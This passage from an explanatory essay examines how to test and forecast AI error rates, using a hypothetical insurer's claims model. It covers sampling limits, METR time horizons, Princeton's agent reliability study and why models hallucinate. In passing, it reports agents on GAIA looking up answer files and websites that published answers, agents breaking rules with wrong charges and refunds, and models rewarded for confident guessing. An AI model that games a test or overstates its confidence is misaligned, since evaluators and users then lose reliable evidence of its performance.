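Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 clean cases show only that the error rate is probably below 1%, and showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. Experts who spent ten minutes on each claim would need 5,000 hours to settle the answers to 30,000 claims.

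If the test finds errors, the insurer needs more cases to support the same limit:

| Limit | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |

The insurer's limit for wrongful denials is 0.3% of claims, so it could require a model to make none in a test of 1,000 claims. The hypothetical model, which wrongly denies 0.5% of claims, would have less than a 1% chance of passing. But a much better model, with a rate of 0.15%, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test would fail fewer good models. With 10,000 claims, the insurer could accept up to 20 wrongful denials and still have an upper bound below 0.3%, and the better model would pass about 92% of the time.

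The insurer can save expert time by having its experts review mainly the claims the model recommends denying, since only those can become wrongful denials. Suppose the model recommends denying 10,000 of the 100,000 claims. The limit of 300 wrongful denials is then 3% of denials, and the rule of three requires a sample of 100 denials with no errors. The insurer would still have to run the model on about 1,000 claims to find 100 denials, but its experts could skip most of the other 900. The experts should review some recommended payments too, so that they can't tell what the model decided on each claim. Measuring wrongful payments requires a separate sample.

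Several things can make the true bound higher than 3/*n*. If the grader misses half of all errors, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Claims from the same clinic may succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated claims. The overall bound also may not hold for small groups. If the insurer sets a 0.3% limit for cancer treatment alone, it needs 1,000 cancer claims with no errors found.

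### What testing alone cannot show

Testing cannot show that a system meets a very strict limit on its failure rate, as two papers about conventional software explained in 1993. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. They also rejected combining several less reliable programs, because confirming that the programs fail independently would take an equally impractical amount of testing.

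Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, we should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. The same reasoning applies to claims. If every error rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at first, the chance that *n* clean claims will be followed by another *n* is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). After 300 clean claims, that is just over 50%.

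Engineers who need stronger assurance have to add other evidence, such as an analysis of the program's design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this could close such a large gap even for conventional software. Khlaaf argues that code analysis doesn't transfer to machine-learned models, which would make the gap harder to close for AI.

The insurer can still test for an ordinary business limit such as 0.3%. But Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a range for autonomous high-stakes work that goes up to 99.999% reliability, and testing for that would take 300,000 cases without an error, or three years of the insurer's claims. The supplier would probably replace the model before then, and the insurer would have to test the new one from the start. An organisation that needs such a low error rate has to rely partly on limiting the harm from each error and on checks in live use.

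### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to forecast rare failures from small samples by measuring how close each case comes to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts, and evaluators can estimate that probability even if they never see the model comply.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, estimated the probability *p* for each request in a small sample and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score was, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a larger number of requests. From a sample of 1,000 requests, for example, they could forecast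 *p* for the riskiest request among 90,000.

Forecasts of the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But averaged on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by far more. Most of the tests also used a substitute for real failures that was easier to measure, the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence.

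*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer. The method alters the model's internal calculations so that it produces harmful answers more often, collects answers from this altered version, and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those was 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated probability is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of this size from 500 answers, and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

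The same study shows how much a small test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when the researchers took only its most probable answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes also raised the estimated probability that another model would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

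Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risks among requests they had set aside, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the set-aside group was only a little over twice the size of the original group, and the random split could put paraphrases of the same request in both. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. It also depends on a model grader to recognise harm.

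All these forecasts depend on the test sample containing the same kinds of case as live use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that the forecast will tend to be too low if live use includes a rare kind of input that the sample lacks. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, the researchers repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group and a large one, forecast the large group's highest risks from the small group, and penalise the model when the forecast is wrong. They report much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of performance. However, this training cannot add the kinds of input that the test sample lacks.

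The insurer could use the same idea to look for near misses, such as a valid claim that the model would deny on 3% of runs. If many near misses involved the same clause, the insurer would have reason to test more claims of that type. But if a new insurance plan contains a clause that the model always misreads, the model may deny every affected claim, and a sample drawn from the old plans would not reveal the problem.

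## Judging whether newer models will make fewer errors

The insurer's model wrongly denies 500 claims a year against a limit of 300. The insurer could wait for a better model, but it would need to estimate how long that might take. Published trends rarely provide such an estimate directly. They show the length of tasks that models can complete, or how many questions they get right in a public test. Converting these figures into an error rate for insurance claims requires assumptions that can change the estimate by years.

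### Task length as a measure of progress

METR calculates its time horizon, the measure of task length described earlier, at success rates of both 50% and 80%. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) summarises METR's first results. METR ran agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. For each model, it fitted a curve of success against task length and used it to estimate the length at which the model would succeed half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, this was 59 minutes, compared with 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

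The 50% horizon had been doubling every 212 days, give or take about 40, and the 80% horizon every 213 days. If the fourfold gap between them held for other models, the best models would take two doublings, or about 14 months, to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time.

METR focuses on the 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate. Confirming a 99% success rate would take about 300 cases without a failure. METR's whole set has fewer tasks than that, and they vary widely in length. Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss that allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

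The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also old. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and ten of the models Zhao analysed in the newer data had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Progress may have sped up since METR measured the seven-month doubling time, so the calculations below also use a doubling time of four months.

Claims handling differs from METR's original tasks. A program could score all of those tasks automatically, and the agents had generous resources and did not have to deal with other agents. An insurance claim may depend on a doctor's ambiguous note or a phone call to a clinic. Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a machine. Ord points out that AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, but they quickly finish rote mathematics that would take people a very long time.

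### From task length to error rate

Ord converts a time horizon into an error rate by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This would be true if a task consisted of many small steps, each equally risky, and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Statisticians call this a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Radioactive decay follows the same model, and the 50% horizon corresponds to the half-life.

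If the 50% horizon is *T*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*). An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the formula equal to a required success rate *p* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

*t* = *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

| Required success rate | Horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Approximate delay behind the 50% horizon, at seven months per doubling |
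|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1 year |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2 years |
| 99% | 1/70 | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 6 years |

The rule puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, at about 50 seconds. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR measured a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data.

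The insurer wants to know how the error rate on a fixed kind of task will change. When the task's length *t* is much shorter than the 50% horizon *T*, the chance of failure is about 0.69 × *t*/*T*, so doubling the horizon halves the error rate. Cutting wrongful denials from 500 to 300 would take 0.7 of a doubling, or about five months at METR's original pace. Cutting the overall error rate from 2% to 0.02% would take 6.6 doublings, or almost four years. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, these reductions would take about three months and just over two years.

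These estimates assume that claims behave like METR's tasks and that wrongful denials fall at the same rate as other errors. They also assume that the hazard stays constant, which Ord no longer believes.

### If the hazard declines during a task

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton analysed METR's data. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *k*, to the simpler model, so that the chance of success becomes 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*). The hazard is constant if *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early stages is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

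Ord changed his mind because *k* was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra number to adjust always fits at least as well. The values of *k* clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

For models with the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, which is worse for an insurer whose tasks are short. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon instead of about 1/70. Errors also fall more slowly, because doubling the horizon divides the error rate on a short task by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, instead of 2. The table gives the insurer's waiting times under both assumptions. The shorter time in each range is based on the horizon doubling every four months, and the longer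 on every seven.

| Reduction in errors | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| From 500 to 300 wrongful denials | 0.7 doublings, 3 to 5 months | 1.2 doublings, 5 to 9 months |
| From 2% of claims to 0.02% | 6.6 doublings, 27 to 47 months | 11 doublings, 44 to 78 months |

The choice of curve makes a difference of a few months for the small reduction, but can add more than two years for the hundredfold one. METR's curve, a third shape called log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he describes horizons at 99% reliability as "deeply uncertain". An organisation that needs an error rate below 1% therefore shouldn't plan around a date taken from one of these curves.

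### What the horizon curve cannot reveal

We cannot tell from a curve showing that success falls as tasks get longer how the moment-to-moment risk of failure changes within any one task. Zhao proves this for the curves that METR and Hamilton fitted, and Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to make the hazard appear to decline, even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent would complete 71% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would then complete only 6% of eight-hour tasks (0.71 to the eighth power). With the mixture, it would complete 25%, because it would finish half of the easy ones. An analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent became less likely to fail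 as it worked.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task of the same kind, because both involve two hours of risk. If the hazard declines during a task, the second hour is safer than a fresh start, so two one-hour successes are as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours.

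Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a declining hazard in any model. The five models with the longest horizons in METR's first dataset showed evidence of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. In the newer dataset, so did three of the five long-horizon models with enough separate runs. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, not those with estimated times, none of the ten long-horizon models showed evidence of a rising hazard.

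The test assumes, among other things, that longer tasks are not harder per minute than shorter ones. If they are, the data would look the same as if agents' mistakes compounded during a task. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations and that researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths. The analysis is also a single-author preprint, so its finding of a rising hazard carries less weight than its mathematical point about the curves.

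In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the length of artificial tasks. In one, an agent had to follow a chain of links in which each link revealed only the next. Seven of nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had sixteen. GPT-4o mini fell from 100% to 7%. The models were mostly small or old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they illustrate how a model can do well on short tasks and still do badly on longer ones.

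In Mittal's other tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a run still on track becomes more likely to go wrong at later steps, because the later average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Mittal's projections to well-known tests are also hard to follow. An average success rate of 61% per step would give about a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the paper gives 42%.

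The insurer can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring the trend on its own work. It could run the supplier's last few models on the same 10,000 claims, all dated after the newest model's training ended. A model that wrongly denies 0.5% of claims would make about 50 such errors, and one that wrongly denies 0.3% would make about 30. Three or four models give only a short trend, but it would show changes in the error the insurer cares about, measured on insurance claims.

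### Testing fifteen models for reliability

A newer model may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be no easier to predict. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models for this pattern, all released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

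The models worked as agents on two tests. GAIA has 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and combining several pieces of information. τ-bench simulates airline customers and was cut down to the 26 tasks with no known faults. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

The researchers scored four dimensions from 0 to 1. For consistency, they measured whether the five runs ended in the same outcome, followed similar steps and used similar amounts of computing. The outcome part averages the consistency score introduced earlier, (2*p* − 1)², over all tasks. For robustness, they rephrased each request five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of dates and database fields. They divided accuracy under these conditions by normal accuracy and capped the result at 1.

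To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and compared that rating with the outcome. To measure safety, they had another model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run, look for broken rules and rate their severity. The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability.

Before it was corrected, the consistency formula overestimated variance by a quarter when there were five runs, so any task on which the runs disagreed at all scored zero, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describes this earlier version, so its consistency scores of 30% to 75% were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

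The corrected formula gives partial credit and is somewhat generous with so few runs. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average, because five tosses always split unevenly. Princeton accepts this in principle because it wants the score to describe the runs it observed, not to estimate results over many more.

### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can handle the airline tasks more consistently because they have a fixed set of tools and a narrow range of valid actions, whereas on GAIA one odd choice of search terms can lead to an entirely different series of steps.

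The table's scores for two OpenAI models show roughly how large the changes are. The τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

| | GPT-5.2, airline | GPT-5.5, airline | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
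| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Runs with no rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% | 99% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was far more accurate than GPT-5.2 but only slightly more consistent. Its runs agreed on about one more task out of 26, which could easily be chance. Princeton considers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

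Consistency also has little connection with accuracy across the 15 agents. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, because the first repeatedly failed the same questions and the second repeatedly succeeded. GPT-5.5 had the third-lowest consistency of the 15. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt the same task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

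Calibration clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination, which an organisation needs to identify the answers it should distrust, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the worst discrimination, at 0.57, little better than chance. An insurer using such a model would have fewer errors to find, but the model's confidence would barely help to find them.

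Most agents handled failing tools and altered data formats well. Rephrased requests caused more trouble, which is odd because rewording seems a smaller disturbance than a failed tool. The size of the effect varied widely, and the newest models generally handled rephrasing somewhat better.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. Across the two tests, the share of runs with no broken rule ranged from 67% to 99%, depending on the agent. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule on the airline tasks, the average severity weight was 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 given to a medium violation, so infrequent violations are not necessarily mild.

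### How far the study supports its conclusion

Accuracy seems to rise much faster than reliability partly because of the scales used to measure them. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and most agents already scored above 0.9 on it, so it had little room to rise. The least reliable of the 15 agents scored 0.69 overall and the most reliable scored 0.87. The most reliable agent's distance from a perfect score was therefore 58% smaller (0.13 compared with 0.31), while its failure rate was 70% lower (25% compared with 83%). Reliability still improved less than accuracy by this measure, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

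The evidence about consistency and discrimination is stronger because neither was close to its maximum, yet both improved little on GAIA. But two tests are too few to support broad conclusions about agents, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one set of surrounding software for each test. They acknowledge that other software might give different results, that the choice of measures is partly subjective, and that a model judging safety can make mistakes. They also warn that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

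The GAIA results also needed correcting. The Princeton researchers found that the agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many visited websites that published them. They blocked access to both for the final version. They also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. The earlier scores therefore included some successes that came from looking up the answers and some failures caused by the missing software rather than by the models.

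The dashboard lists no model newer than those in the final paper, and Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The dashboard therefore cannot show whether newer models follow the same pattern.

### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

One objection to this exercise is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence would be accurate for every answer.

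In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect model, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably remain so as researchers keep devising harder tests. As long as agents are imperfect, two with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictable their failures are and how well they handle rephrased requests.

The insurer's model is right 98% of the time, which is closer to perfect accuracy than any agent in the study. At that level, the average consistency score cannot be below 0.92. The model would score 0.92 if it had a 2% chance of error on every claim, and 1 if it always got the same 2,000 claims wrong. Both scores are well above the agents' 0.6 to 0.84. But engineers could look for a pattern in the errors only if the model kept getting the same claims wrong, because errors that were equally likely on every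 claim would have no pattern. The objection that high accuracy pushes the consistency score up is therefore correct, but it still matters to the insurer whether the errors are random or repeated.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also consider whether reliability is improving slowly. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. For this reason, they reject a straight-line extension of the recent trend, which would have agents reaching perfect reliability in three years.

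Progress could still be fast even if each tenfold reduction in errors is equally hard. In Ord's constant-hazard model, each reduction also takes the same number of doublings of the time horizon, about 3.3. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 13 months if it doubles every four. If the hazard instead declines, with *k* at 0.6, it would take 22 to 39 months. The disagreement about whether agents will reach 99.9% soon is mostly about whether the exponential trend will continue and whether it applies to the task in question.

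### Fewer wrong answers or fewer answers

Accuracy on factual questions has risen across the models in the Princeton study, from 12.9% for the weakest agent on GAIA to 79.2% for the strongest. But GAIA gives credit only for answers that match the reference exactly, so an agent that admits it doesn't know scores the same as one that invents a wrong answer. The score therefore doesn't show how many of an agent's other answers were confidently wrong.

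A developer can reduce wrong answers by making a model know more or by teaching it to abstain when it doesn't know. Suppose an older model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 400. A newer model that knows 700 and guesses wrongly on the rest makes 300 errors. If the developer instead taught the older model to abstain on 300 of the questions it couldn't answer, it would make only 100 errors. The newer model would still have the higher accuracy, at 70% against 60%. But it would give wrong answers to 100% of the questions it didn't know, compared with 25% for the retrained older model.

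An insurer comparing two versions of a model should ask how many of the same cases each version answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. A version that makes fewer errors because it declines more cases may still be worthwhile, but it creates work for claims handlers.

Developers influence this balance by tuning a model after pretraining, in which it learns from a large body of text. For example, they may reward the answers that graders prefer. Tuning can change how readily a model answers and how much confidence it expresses, even if it adds little to the model's knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues think better tuning probably explains why recent models are less overconfident and break fewer rules. They cannot confirm this because the developers don't publish how they train their leading models.

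A model can also become better calibrated just by becoming more accurate, with no change in how it reports its confidence. If an agent reported 90% confidence on every task and its accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 30 percentage points to 10. The results on the airline tasks are close to this example. Accuracy rose from 60% for GPT-5.2 to 80% for GPT-5.5, and the average gap shrank from 27 points to 11.

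Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its accuracy on GAIA as 62.8%, about the same as GPT-5.2's on the airline tasks. At that accuracy, an agent that always claimed 90% confidence would have a gap of 27 points, but GPT-5.5's gap was 12. It seems to have lowered its stated confidence on the harder test, so greater accuracy is probably not the whole explanation. It is still unknown whether tuning caused the difference, because the comparison is between finished models, not versions of one model before and after tuning.

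Each new version of the model gives the insurer a reason to recheck any rule based on confidence. Suppose the insurer sends a claim to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 85%. If the supplier tunes the next version to state lower confidence on all claims, the rule could send thousands more claims to staff without catching many more errors. If tuning leads the model to state higher confidence, wrongful denials that used to fall below 85% could pass unchecked, even if the new version makes fewer errors overall.

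## Recognising errors that progress alone may not remove

If the insurer waits for a better model, some of the 500 wrongful denials will probably disappear. Others may remain because a more capable model wouldn't fix their causes. The claim file may lack a document, the instructions may be out of date, or the developer may have trained the model to guess when it lacks information. The insurer has to deal with these causes itself or ask its supplier to.

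### Why pretraining produces false statements

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why language models hallucinate. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI. In an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

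The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Generating valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, so a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also produce false ones.

To make this precise, imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Call the number of plausible falsehoods |E| and the number of valid statements |V|. The model labels a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. It can then make two kinds of mistake:

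- It may label a falsehood valid. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|. Such falsehoods are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.
- It may label a true statement invalid. Suppose such statements make up a share *s* of the training text, and so *s*/2 of the test. A well-trained model puts a total probability of about *s* on everything below the cutoff. The true statements there can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to falsehoods.

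Adding the two together gives the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the cutoff under the model and their total probability in the training text. It measures a kind of calibration that concerns the probabilities a model assigns to text, not the confidence it states in an answer. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

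The bound matters most when falsehoods far outnumber truths. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model has no information about people's birthdays, it can only guess on the test, so its misclassification rate is about 50% and nearly all the birthdays it states will be wrong.

### The floor set by facts seen once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but people's birthdays are arbitrary. The model's error rate on such arbitrary facts depends on what share of them is missing from the training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this share from the number of facts that appear exactly once.

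Suppose a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting is a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in a training set appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays aren't in the set. A pretrained model imitates the mix of statements it learned from, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates would also be for such people. It has to guess these dates, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong. The model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

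The model may have memorised a fact that appears once, so it does not necessarily get that fact wrong. The share of facts that appear once only indicates how many others are missing.

The exact bound is lower than 20% because it subtracts a margin for chance, which shrinks as the training set grows. If δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum of 18% for 100 million training examples, but only about 8% for a million. The supplement to the *Nature* article also describes a simple program that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

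### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions a model is asked in use resemble those in its training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, so real models may do worse than the bound.

The bound also assumes a pretrained model that still imitates its training text. Later tuning can teach the model to say "I don't know" where it would have invented a date. The model then no longer imitates that text, so the bound no longer applies. The researchers accept this and say a well-tuned model should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

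The 20% figure also applies only to arbitrary facts. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because every capital appears many times in the training text, and for such facts the bound gives no minimum error rate. If the insurer asked a model when a patient's cover began without supplying the file, the model could only guess. If the file is in the prompt, the model can read the date. It may still misread the date, but a better model should make that mistake less often.

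Progress should also reduce errors that come from a poor fit between the model and the task. Language models are bad at counting letters because they process tokens instead of letters. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. They suspect that invented references, like those in the Deloitte report, have a similar cause, because most publications appear in many places, so the minimum error rate for them should be low.

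### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Even if tuning can remove these errors, tuned models still hallucinate, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests, like GAIA, score declining to answer the same as a wrong answer. A model with even a 1% chance of being right therefore raises its expected score by guessing, and a developer who chooses the model with the highest score will tend to choose one that guesses.

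Of the ten widely used tests the researchers looked at, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even so, its marking instructions could give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to "I don't know" and 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, and it did not answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

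The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so a tester who wants answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence of *t* should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%.

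Some tests already favour abstaining over a wrong answer, but not strongly enough for high-stakes work. Kalai and colleagues mention a net score, used by Anthropic, that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing raises the expected score whenever a model's confidence is above 50%. Each question in *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts, and a model gets one point for each correct fact or one point for abstaining. A model therefore gains by answering whenever it expects to get more than one fact in three right. The insurer would want a far higher threshold, and a higher one for denials than for payments, since in its example a wrongful denial does 25 times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

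Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. An organisation could then test a model at the penalty that suits its decisions.

### Testing the effect of different scoring rules

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The table shows the results before and after this check. The figures are calculated from the published scores, so each may be out by a percentage point.

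| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But if each wrong answer lost a point, the check would improve every model's score.

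When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different version of the check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain in accuracy comes partly from that change.

Telling the models about the penalty did not make them cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. They answered questions on which their chance of being right was well below the stated threshold of 75% or 90%.

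The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage one way of reducing errors. It doesn't show that developers would train better models if the popular tests changed, because nobody retrained a model. The error rates are also weak evidence about insurance claims, since SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts and a claims model is given the documents it needs.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

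Some researchers argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that any language model a computer can run will hallucinate on some task that another program could do correctly.

The theorem shows only that such a task exists. The model might rarely fail on it, and nobody might ever set it. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) similarly notes that any model that gives every possible text some probability will sometimes produce a false one, so it is more useful to ask how often this happens.

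OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the preprint, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions cannot be answered from the available information.

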